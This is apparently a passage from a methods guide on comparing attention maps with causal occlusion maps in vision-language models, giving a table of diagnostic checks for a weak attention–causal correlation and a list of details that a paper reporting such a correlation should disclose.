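| Blank or swap the whole image | Margin barely changes | The model hardly uses the image, so the causal map is flat |
| Make the attention map on a blank or swapped image | Ranking barely changes | Attention reflects position, not content |
| Repeat the causal map with another fill | The two maps disagree | Effects of the fill, or a very weak signal |
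| Shift the grid by half a patch | The two maps disagree | Evidence smaller than a patch or on a border |
| Hide groups as well as single patches | Only the groups have a large effect | Redundant or widely spread evidence |
| Measure the interaction of patches and words | Clearly negative | The question can replace the image |
| Remove sinks and recompute | ρ rises clearly | Sinks distort the attention ranking |
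| Try other heads and reading tokens, then test on new images | ρ becomes clearly positive | The original attention map was a poor summary |
| Compare top-k overlap with ρ | Overlap well above mismatched pairs | Unimportant patches dominate ρ |
| Use images with a known, extended decisive region | ρ stays near zero there too | A fault in the attention map or the procedure |
| All of the above | Reliable causal map, no head or token agrees with it | Attention misses the evidence |

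A paper that reports such a correlation should disclose:

- the reading token, layers and heads, any blurring of the map, and which data determined these choices
- the patch size, the fill, and whether the shifts are signed or absolute
- how far the margin moves with a blank and a swapped image
- the Spearman correlation between two causal maps made with different fills
- the distribution of ρ over images, and its average for mismatched pairs
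- top-k overlap for values of $k$ fixed in advance, and a group deletion test with random groups of the same size and shape
- the value of ρ that the same procedure gives where the decisive region is known
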